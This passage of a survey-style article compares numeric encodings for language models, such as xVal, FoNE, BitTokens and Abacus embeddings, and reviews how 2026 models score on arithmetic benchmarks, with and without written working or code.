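NumGPT uses several output heads to write a number. The first predicts whether the next item is text or a number. If it is a number, a second head predicts the exponent from a fixed list, and a third predicts the leading part as a single quantity. The loss for the leading part grows with the squared error, so a closer prediction is penalized less. But the same error of 0.01 in the leading part changes the answer by 1 when the exponent is 2 and by 10,000 when it is 6.

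Jin and colleagues compared NumGPT with a model of the same design that used ordinary tokens. Both had to judge whether an answer was right, so guessing would score about 50%. On questions such as how many grams two eggs weigh, NumGPT scored 97.2% and the ordinary model 79.0%. On addition and subtraction problems, the scores were 88.1% and 49.9%. The two models scored almost the same when comparing two numbers.

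In another test, the models had to write answers larger than 10,000. NumGPT's typical error was about 7%, compared with 25% for the ordinary model. For an answer of 10,060, a 7% error is about 700, which is good for an estimate but poor for addition. The test also didn't measure how often each model was exactly right, so the ordinary model could have done better on that.

### xVal: one token scaled by the value

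xVal (2023) is simpler. Every number shares one token, [NUM], and the model receives that token's vector multiplied by the number. Language models rescale their vectors to a standard length between layers, which interferes with a value stored in the length. Kreitner and colleagues explain that xVal therefore has to squeeze all numbers into the range from −5 to 5.

Suppose the largest number in the data is 1,000. Then 347 becomes 1.735 and 348 becomes 1.740. If the largest number is a million, 347 and 348 become 0.001735 and 0.001740, and a model that stores values with limited precision may not be able to tell them apart.

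When the model predicts [NUM], a separate output head computes the value from the final vector as one quantity, so it might return 346.8 instead of 347. According to Ni, this works very well for scientific data but poorly for tasks that need precise digits. An error of 0.2 makes a sum wrong, even though it would be harmless in a temperature reading.

### Fourier embeddings: a pair of coordinates for each power of ten

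Zhou and colleagues had found waves in the number embeddings of pretrained models. Fourier number embeddings (FoNE, 2025), by the same four researchers and a fifth, build such waves in from the start. Like the helix, FoNE places a number on several circles, with one circle for each power of ten. For 347, the first three pairs of coordinates are:

| Period | Angle | Coordinates | What the position encodes |
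|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 252° | (−0.31, −0.95) | the last digit, 7 |
| 100 | 169.2° | (−0.98, 0.19) | the last two digits, 47 |
| 1,000 | 124.9° | (−0.57, 0.82) | all three digits, 347 |

More pairs cover larger numbers and decimals, and the model adds all the pairs to the vector of a single number token. Going from 347 to 348 moves the point by 36° on the first circle but only 0.36° on the third, so the encoding clearly distinguishes the last digit and also represents size smoothly.

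For output, the model's final vector holds a pair of values for each digit of the number. The read-out compares each pair with ten fixed points on a circle, one for each digit from 0 to 9, and picks the closest. The points are 36° apart, so a pair can be almost 18° off and still give the right digit.

As with the helix, adding angles works for addition but not for multiplication. Kreitner and colleagues tried to get around this by encoding the logarithm of each number, since adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the numbers. That made addition hard instead. They also tried to give a model both encodings and let it choose between them, but couldn't get this to work.

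### BitTokens: the number in binary

Kreitner and colleagues' own encoding, BitTokens, uses the 64 bits in which computers normally store decimal numbers. In this format, 347 is 1.35546875 × 2⁸:

| Part | Bits | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | 0 | positive |
| Exponent (11 bits) | 10000000111 | 1031, minus a fixed 1023, gives 8 |
| Fraction (52 bits) | 01011011, then 44 zeros | 1.35546875 |

Each bit becomes one value in the number's vector, −1 for a 0 and 1 for a 1. The vector also contains the bits of 1/347, which help with division. This format keeps at least 15 significant digits and covers numbers up to about 10³⁰⁸, so BitTokens don't have xVal's problem with range.

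A small output layer decodes a number by estimating the probability that each bit is 1 and rounding it to 0 or 1. BitTokens uses a separate cross-entropy loss for each bit, which rewards exact digits rather than numerical closeness. If the right answer is 7 (0111 in binary), an answer of 8 (1000) has all four bits wrong, while an answer of 3 (0011) has only one wrong, so 8 has the higher loss although it is closer. The size of the error from a single wrong bit also depends on which bit it is. In the code for 347, changing the last 1 in the fraction gives 346, but changing the last bit of the exponent gives 173.5.

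In return, the model can work on the bits directly. To multiply two numbers, it adds the exponents and multiplies the fractions, as computer hardware does, without first decoding a set of waves.

### Where BitTokens win and lose

Kreitner and colleagues trained their small models on six number tasks and ordinary text at the same time. The table shows how often the models gave exactly the right answer on five of these tasks, which for arithmetic means correct to 15 significant digits.

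| Task | Single digits | xVal | FoNE | BitTokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest or largest in a list | 99.1% | 0.1% | 85.9% | 99.9% |
| Sorting | 95.5% | 0% | 57.4% | 99.8% |
| Addition and subtraction | 96.2% | 0.2% | 76.7% | 97.7% |
| Multiplication | 78.4% | 3.0% | 16.4% | 97.8% |
| Division | 51.4% | 1.3% | 13.6% | 98.2% |

BitTokens do much better than single-digit tokens at multiplication and division, and slightly better at the other tasks. A multiplication takes about 8 tokens in total with BitTokens, including the question, compared with 50 for single digits.

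The test suits BitTokens because every number in it fits the 64-bit format without loss. It is close to the worst possible test for xVal, which wasn't designed to represent 15 digits exactly. Kreitner and colleagues predicted that FoNE would have trouble with multiplication, but their argument doesn't explain why FoNE sorted so badly.

BitTokens' lead over single digits also depends on training with easy problems before hard ones. Without that ordering, BitTokens scored 0.385 in multiplication, against 0.484 for single digits, and 0.376 in division, against 0.560. These scores measure roughly what share of the 15 digits is right before the first mistake. The use of binary also mattered. When Kreitner and colleagues used decimal digits in the single token instead of bits, the multiplication score fell from 0.992 to 0.526.

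Three other tasks were so hard that Kreitner and colleagues trained a separate model for each. BitTokens lost to single digits on all three:

| Task | Single digits | BitTokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average of a list | 0.965 | 0.534 |
| Powers and roots | 0.450 | 0.391 |
| Standard deviation | 0.420 | 0.354 |

For averages, this means about 14 correct digits against 8. To average several numbers, a model has to add them and then divide. A model that writes single digits can refine the answer as it goes, while a model with BitTokens has to produce the whole number in one step. Kreitner and colleagues suggest combining BitTokens with written steps, so that a model could write the sum as one token and the average as another, but they haven't tested this.

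### Keeping the digits and adding a signal

Some methods keep the digits and add information to them. Abacus embeddings (2024) give each digit an extra vector that marks its place within its number. In 347, the 7 gets the vector for the first place, the 4 for the second and the 3 for the third. Like the letters in a4 b9 c9 d9, these vectors let the model match digits by place. The model still outputs ordinary digits, which need no decoding.

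In the original experiments, models trained on sums of up to 20 digits got as many as 99% of 100-digit sums right. The count started from a random place each time during training, so the vectors for later places got some training too. The models also wrote their numbers in reverse and passed the text through the same layers repeatedly, so the result wasn't due to the embeddings alone. The embeddings also don't directly encode a number's size, since a 7 in the first place has the same extra vector whether the number is 7 or 7,000,007.

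In January 2026, *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* proposed putting a special token before a number's digits to signal its size, so 347 becomes <num>, 3, 4, 7. A small network computes the vector for <num> from the number's value, its sign, and how many digits and decimal places it has. The model therefore receives the number's size before it processes the first digit.

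Writing a number is harder, because the model has to produce <num> before it has chosen the digits. Another small network therefore estimates the vector from the model's current state, and the model then writes the digits as usual. Training has three parts:

total loss = loss with the true vector + loss with the estimated vector + 0.5 × (1 − cosine similarity of the two vectors)

Without the second part, the model would always see the true vector in training and could copy the answer from it. Each example must go through the model twice, which doubles the computation needed for training.

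The researchers trained small models from scratch on most of the *Number Cookbook* tasks, with numbers of up to seven digits. The <num> token raised average accuracy from 68.7% to 72.4%. It helped most with multiplication, which rose from 24.5% to 36.7%, and with writing a division as a fraction, which rose from 46.4% to 64.6%. Addition gained only about two points, and division with a whole-number answer fell by three. An older method, which has the model state the number of digits in words before it answers, did worse overall (63.3%) but better on multiplication (54.5%). The <num> token's average gain of under four points is modest for twice the training compute, and most of the accuracy came from the digits themselves.

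### Fine-tuning a model that already exists

Most of these results come from small models trained with the new encoding from the start. Everything a pretrained model has learned about numbers depends on its old tokens. Ni argues that this makes most changes to the encoding impractical, and estimates that switching a pretrained model to xVal would take about as much compute as pretraining it.

The main evidence comes from *Number Cookbook*, where Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on all their tasks at once. They used a common method that saves computation by training a small set of added values instead of the whole model. Fine-tuning worked well without any change to how the model handles numbers. After only 800 training steps, the model matched or beat GPT-4o on several tasks, including adding decimals and finding the larger of two numbers, but it improved little on tasks about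 individual digits. Yang and colleagues conclude that on many tasks, the model had been held back more by a lack of varied practice with numbers than by a lack of ability.

They then repeated the fine-tuning with changes that had helped small models trained from scratch. These are the results for adding numbers of five to eight digits:

| Version of the model | Whole numbers | Decimals |
|---|---|---|
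| No fine-tuning | 38% | 47% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 65% | 71% |
| With single-digit tokens | 59% | 30% |
| With single-digit tokens and reversed digits | 20% | 30% |
| With the position signal removed | 4% | 6% |

Every change did worse than plain fine-tuning, and most left the model worse than it was at the start. Single-digit tokens did the least damage on whole numbers, probably because Llama 3.1 already has a token for each digit. Yang and colleagues tried various settings, but the changes didn't help in any of them.

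This is good evidence that what a model learns in pretraining is hard to change later. It is only indirect evidence about the encodings in this section, because Yang and colleagues didn't test xVal, FoNE or Abacus embeddings in these runs. Longer training that updated all of the model's weights might also have produced better results.

Training the model to follow written rules step by step worked better. It raised accuracy on multiplying two-digit fractions from 50% with plain fine-tuning to 93%. But each answer took about 17 times as long, and with a limit of 2,000 tokens the model could only multiply fractions of up to three digits.

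### Adding an encoding after pretraining

A newer study suggests that pretrained models can take on a new encoding if the old tokens stay. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, fine-tuned several pretrained models on 50,000 additions. For the larger ones, they computed a vector for each number from waves like FoNE's, plus its sign and the logarithm of its size, and added it to the ordinary embeddings:

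new embedding = old embedding + g × number vector

The model learns g, which sets how strongly the new signal counts. It can start from what it already knows and use the number vector only where it helps. Barman and colleagues also tried an Abacus-style signal for each digit's place. These are the results for Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 600 million parameters, after training on numbers of up to 20 digits:

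| Method | Up to 20 digits | 21–22 digits | 23–24 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Added number vectors | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
| Abacus-style places | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

Both methods clearly beat plain fine-tuning, so the constraint that Ni describes isn't absolute. Larger models gained less. Lucie-7B was trained on numbers of up to 30 digits, and the number vectors raised its accuracy on sums one or two digits longer than that from 13.6% to 33.6%.

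The improvement can't be credited to the number vectors alone, because Barman and colleagues also trained those models with extra losses that rewarded keeping track of things like carries and the length of the answer. The Abacus-style result is also far weaker than the original, where accuracy held up to 100 digits.

A probe of Llama 3.2 1B's internal representations could read the last digit of the sum only 12.7% of the time after plain fine-tuning, but 84.8% of the time with the number vectors and extra losses. Accuracy still fell on longer numbers, from 97.7% within the training range to 26.7% for one or two extra digits and 0.1% for three or four.

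For smaller models, Barman and colleagues replaced the number tokens and had a separate decoder write the answer, starting with the units digit. GPT-2's accuracy on sums of up to six digits rose from 30.2% to 99.5%. This took far less training than a new round of pretraining, but the model only had to learn addition. A general model would also have to relearn what it knows about years, prices and phone numbers, which these experiments don't test. The case for changing the encoding of a large pretrained model is therefore still weak. Adding a signal to it is promising, but the evidence so far comes only from addition.

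### Do leading models use such encodings?

There is no public evidence that any leading model gives numbers their own encoding. Kreitner and colleagues tested eight models from 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek v3.1, and all of them read numbers as ordinary tokens. Companies don't publish everything about their newer models, so one of those models could use an undisclosed special encoding.

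Kreitner and colleagues haven't tried BitTokens in a large model, and they list several practical problems. A program has to find the numbers in a text and select which ones to encode. Software versions 3.10 and 3.1 are different, but as numbers they are equal. NumGPT's program turns "23%" into 0.23 and "2,300" into 2300, so the model doesn't receive the form the writer used. A model also needs a way to determine whether to write a price as 12.5 or 12.50.

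Such problems matter less when a model only has to read numbers. *Tokenizing Numerical and Embedding Features for LLM RecSys* (2026) describes a system that recommends products and feeds their prices to a language model as Fourier codes. The system gets the prices from a database rather than having to find them in prose, and the model never has to write them out.

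## How well do the models of 2026 handle numbers?

The leading models of 2026 do well at arithmetic with short numbers. With longer numbers, they still make many mistakes when they answer quickly, but far fewer when they write out their working at length or run a program. The most detailed results come from Ni, who tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 and published the scores in August 2026. Ni tested Gemini with both minimal and high "thinking", which is the working a model writes before its visible answer.

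### Scores on Number Cookbook

Ni's main test used the exercises from *Number Cookbook*, split into shorter and longer numbers. These are the percentages of answers that were exactly right, and of digits that were right:

| Model | Exact, shorter | Digits, shorter | Exact, longer | Digits, longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.6 | 89.5 | 40.2 | 65.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.2 | 88.2 | 50.0 | 62.0 |
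| Gemini 3, minimal thinking | 92.5 | not reported | 63.4 | not reported |
| Gemini 3, high thinking | 86.4 | not reported | 85.0 | not reported |

Ni calls the shorter numbers "in-domain" and the longer ones "out-of-domain", which implies that the models were trained only on the shorter ones. Those terms suit a small model that researchers train themselves, but outsiders don't know how long the numbers in these companies' training data were.

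GPT-5.4 got fewer answers exactly right than Claude but more digits right. If the digit-match score is an average over all the questions, GPT-5.4's wrong answers to the shorter problems had about 55% of their digits right, compared with 34% for Claude's. GPT-5.4 seems to have made more small errors, while more of Claude's wrong answers were far off, or perhaps in a form that the scorer couldn't read.

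Ni also sorted the tasks into reading and procedures. Reading includes comparing numbers, converting them to another format, rounding them and counting their digits. Procedures include arithmetic and picking out a particular digit. Every model did better at reading, by an average of 19 percentage points with shorter numbers and 27 with longer ones. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, by Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, found a similar contrast in models that accept text, images and sound. The models could identify the numbers accurately in each form but failed to multiply long ones exactly.

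### What extra thinking adds

On the longer numbers, high thinking raised Gemini 3's exact match from 63.4% to 85.0%. It also raised the average number of tokens per question from 293 to 6,247. If those averages hold for the longer numbers, each additional correct answer took about 28,000 more tokens.

At the minimal thinking setting, Gemini used no thinking tokens, but its visible answers averaged 169 tokens, compared with 38 at the high setting. The questions were the same, so most of the extra text was probably working that the model wrote out in its answer. The comparison is therefore between a little working and a lot.

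Written working helps because it breaks a calculation into parts that the model can handle one at a time. To multiply 1,234 by 5,678, a model can write:

- 1,234 × 5,000 = 6,170,000
- 1,234 × 600 = 740,400
- 1,234 × 70 = 86,380
- 1,234 × 8 = 9,872

The model can then add the four results to get 7,006,652. Each line requires multiplying by only one non-zero digit, and the model can look back at earlier lines instead of keeping the results in its internal vectors. If it answered directly, it would have to write the first digit, 7, before it had written any of these products.

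Reading a number involves fewer such steps. If a model misreads 5,678 as 5,768, all its later working will use the wrong number. Ni argues that this is why high thinking helped more with procedures, where it added 28.7 points on the longer numbers, than with reading, where it added 9.3. On this view, thinking lets the model store intermediate results, but it can't change how the tokeniser split the question.

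Part of the difference may come from reading having less room to improve. If Gemini started at 80% on reading and 53% on procedures, a difference equal to the average gap of 27 points, gains of 9.3 and 28.7 points would remove just under half of the reading errors and about 60% of the procedural ones. By this measure, extra thinking would still help more with procedures, but much less than three times as much.

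A model can change how a number is split into tokens by rewriting it, if it has learned or been told to do so. GPT-3.5 added much more accurately after it rewrote numbers with commas. In tests by Reddy and colleagues with unfamiliar digits, naming the script made no noticeable difference, but a prompt in the script's own language that also matched each symbol to an ordinary digit helped. They estimated that this prompt would raise a 50% chance of a correct answer to about 64%.

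### Scores that are hard to believe

Ni tested the same models on parts of NumericBench, where numbers mostly appear in context, and on GSM-Symbolic, the school word problems with altered numbers. The last row gives results for a harder version of those problems, with an extra clause that affects the answer.

| Test | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3, minimal | Gemini 3, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
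| NumericBench, arithmetic | 84.2 | 71.0 | 77.0 | 77.2 |
| NumericBench, arithmetic in context | 84.8 | 73.2 | 77.2 | 77.0 |
| NumericBench, lists of 100 numbers | 98.3 | 33.9 | 66.3 | 69.2 |
| GSM-Symbolic | 96.8 | 75.7 | 26.4 | 78.2 |
| GSM-Symbolic, extra clause | 94.3 | 85.5 | 10.5 | 56.3 |

GPT-5.4, the weakest of the three on *Number Cookbook*, came first in every row. Ni takes this as evidence that skill with bare numbers doesn't carry over to numbers in prose. That may be true in general, but several of the scores are so odd that they probably reflect something besides numeracy.

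Gemini 3 with minimal thinking got only 26.4% of the word problems right. It solved 92.5% of the shorter *Number Cookbook* exercises, and leading models get more than 95% on the original problems that GSM-Symbolic is based on. One explanation is that Gemini answered immediately, without working through the several steps that a word problem takes.

Another possible explanation is that a limit on answer length cut Gemini off before it reached the final number. Problems with an extra clause need longer solutions, so a limit would affect them more, and Gemini's score fell on them at both settings. At the high setting it fell by 22 points, while GPT-5.4's fell by 2.5. But a model that was bad at word problems would also do worse on the harder version, so the pattern doesn't prove that answers were cut off.

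Claude's scores are harder to explain by ability, because it did almost 10 points better on the harder version. Chance is an unlikely reason, since it would typically shift the difference by about three points if each version had, for example, 400 questions. The scorer could have produced this result if it missed Claude's answer more often in replies to the easier version.

A model's score can depend heavily on how the scorer extracts its answer. If the correct sum in an addition problem is 1234, Bie and colleagues' scorer accepts "1,234" but rejects "1 234", because it treats the space as a break between two numbers. It also accepts "Maybe the answer is 1234, but really it is 9999", because one of the numbers is right. A stricter rule would reject that reply, and a rule that took the last number would read the answer as 9999.

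Ni doesn't report the rule for extracting answers, the limit on their length or the number of questions behind each score. Without the models' replies, readers can't tell how many of the errors were wrong calculations. Problems with format may also have lowered the NumericBench scores. High thinking made almost no difference to Gemini's arithmetic there, although it helped greatly with long numbers on *Number Cookbook*. If the scorer rejected answers with the wrong number of decimal places, for instance, more thinking wouldn't help.

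With high thinking, Gemini got about 14% of the shorter problems in *Number Cookbook* wrong and 15% of the longer ones. Calculation errors usually become more common as numbers get longer, so many of these failures may have had another cause. Ni attributes the drop in accuracy from 92.5% to 86.4% on shorter numbers to "overthinking", in which a model reaches a correct answer and then abandons it. That is possible, but the model may instead have reached a limit that stopped it before it finished thinking.

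The paper also shows signs of carelessness. It credits *Number Cookbook* to the wrong authors, gives 44 combinations of task and number format where the original has 41, and still has a note in its reference list to verify an entry. Its broad finding that long numbers are harder and that thinking helps with them agrees with other research, but its rankings of the three models are much less reliable, especially on word problems.

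### Multiplication by newer models

Companies have released stronger models since those in Ni's test. In an informal check, sanand0 (2025), in *LLM Mental Math*, gave models seven multiplication problems, from 12 × 12 up to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. In an update of June 2026, models tried each problem five times:

| Model | Correct out of 35 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3 | 35 |
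| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 Mini | 30 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 10 |

A model that failed only on the largest problem would score exactly 30. The perfect scores show that some models can now multiply two nine-digit numbers reliably in ordinary use. The check allowed written steps, so the scores don't show that a model can do this without them. In the first round, in May 2025, one of OpenAI's models rewrote the second number in 1,234,567 × 8,901,234 as 9,000,000 − 98,766, as a person might.

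No model solved the nine-digit problem in that first round, partly because the test's expected answer was wrong. The correct product, 121,932,631,112,635,269, has 18 digits, but the program that calculated the expected answer used JavaScript, whose ordinary numbers are exact only up to about 16 digits. The nearest value it can store is five too low, so a model that gave the exact product could have been marked wrong. sanand0 corrected the answer in 2026 but didn't test the older models again, so the improvement since 2025 may be smaller than it looks.

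There are fewer results for arithmetic without written steps. Bie and colleagues told models to "Write just the answer" to their addition problems, but a model can obey that instruction and still think before it replies. They also tested only models from 2025 or earlier. There is little public evidence of how well the newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, do elementary arithmetic, with or without written steps. The errors GPT-5.4 made may well have disappeared in its successors.

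### Training on answers that a program can check

The first models to write out their working did so because a prompt told them to, or showed them worked examples. This is called chain-of-thought prompting. Developers later began to train models to produce useful working, through reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at a problem with a known answer, and a program checks each result. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. In a simple version, the strength of the correction for each attempt is

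correction = reward − average reward of all the attempts

Suppose a model tries 47 × 83 eight times and gets the right answer, 3,901, twice. Each right answer gets a reward of 1 and each wrong one gets 0, so the average is 0.25. Subtracting this average from each reward gives a correction of +0.75 for each success and −0.25 for each failure. If all eight attempts had failed, every correction would be 0 and the model would learn nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need problems that the model can already solve some of the time.

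Arithmetic suits this method because a program can generate any number of problems and check the answers exactly. Unlike with cross-entropy, the model doesn't have to copy a particular solution. It can add from the left, add from the right or round first, and it earns the reward if the result is right. The drawback, as with training on DROP, is that a wrong method that happens to give the right number earns the reward too. The simple reward also ignores numerical distance, so an answer of 3,902 earns the same 0 as an answer of 12.

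Ni names OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 as examples of models trained this way, and credits these reasoning models with the largest improvement among the methods in the survey. The informal multiplication check gives mixed support. In May 2025, OpenAI's reasoning models got six of the seven problems right, more than any other models. DeepSeek's ordinary model, V3, did better than its reasoning model, R1, but with only seven problems, that could easily be luck.

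### Calculators and code

A model that can run programs doesn't need to do long sums itself. For the town that grew from 9,870 to 12,345 people, it only has to write "12345 − 9870", and an ordinary program returns 2,475. According to Bolton and colleagues, commercial products often use such tools for larger calculations.

In the addition tests by Bie and colleagues, only the version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code stayed accurate on long sums. It usually wrote a short Python script. It still made some mistakes, either because it didn't run code or because it copied the result incorrectly.

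A model that uses code must still read the text correctly, as it had to with the calculator in Pre-Calc. Suppose a report says, "In 1990 the town had 9,870 people, and it has gained 2,475 since." A model that mistakes the year for a number of people might write code to add 1990 and 9870. The program will correctly return 11,860, but the model should have added 9,870 and 2,475. Ni recommends running code by default in finance, engineering and medicine, and checking the formula before trusting the result.

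Ni describes results calculated this way as exact by construction. That is true for whole numbers in Python, which stores them at any length, but not for every tool. If a model had used JavaScript in the ordinary way to multiply the nine-digit numbers in the multiplication check, it would have got the same faulty answer.

### DROP scores since GPT-3

General models have also made large gains on DROP, the test that NT5 was built for. In 2020, OpenAI reported an F1 of 36.5 for GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and was given a few worked examples in its prompt. T5-Small, which had 60 million parameters but had been trained on DROP, scored higher. In 2023, OpenAI reported 64.1 for GPT-3.5 and 80.9 for GPT-4, again with only a few examples. GPT-4 therefore beat NT5's score of 70.8 without any fine-tuning on DROP.

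DeepSeek reported 91.6 for V3 in December 2024 and 92.2 for R1 a month later. These scores are slightly higher than the 90.1 scored by QDGAT with ALBERT, the best specialised system in NT5's comparison, and four to five points below the human score of 96.4. The setups differed, so a difference of a point or two between systems means little.

R1 led V3 by only 0.6 points, even though it had much more training in reasoning. DROP's sums are short, and both models could probably do nearly all of them. The remaining errors may come as much from ambiguous questions and the wording of answers as from numbers. DROP has also been public since 2019, so some of its questions and answers may have been in the newer models' training text. It was a demanding test for NT5, but it is no longer a good way to compare leading models.

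### Arithmetic and the Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis concerns where the zeta function equals zero, and it has consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge made the proof with Claude over months of repeated work, and that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

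The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent checkers accepted the proof itself.

A model could help prove theorems yet fail at addition, which people learn much earlier, because it works under very different conditions in each. In an addition test, it usually has one attempt, and a single wrong digit makes the answer wrong, whereas in a research project it can try an idea, have it checked, and try something else.

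A small calculation shows how much this matters. If a model gets each column of a sum right 99% of the time, its chance of getting all 500 columns of a very long sum right is

0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%

Now suppose that each attempt at one step of a proof has only a 1% chance of success, but a checker catches every failure. The chance that at least one of 500 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

The second figure is too optimistic because real attempts aren't independent, and a model may repeat the same mistake. Even so, a model that usually fails can make steady progress if it can tell when an attempt has succeeded. In the sum, nothing corrects the model's few mistakes, so it fails despite being nearly always right.

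Earlier work on the same function also produced a result despite many failures. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude, when asked to prove the hypothesis, had instead found a new result about the function's zeros, even though all 650 ideas from its first round had failed. Claude also wrote hundreds of Python scripts during the work, so programs could do much of the calculating.

Research mathematics also involves little of the arithmetic in these tests. A proof in number theory may reason about all prime numbers without adding two 50-digit numbers, and when a step needs a calculation, Lean can carry it out or check it. So the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is very weak evidence about how well Claude adds long numbers without help. Whether a model can contribute to a proof is equally hard to judge from a low score on such sums.
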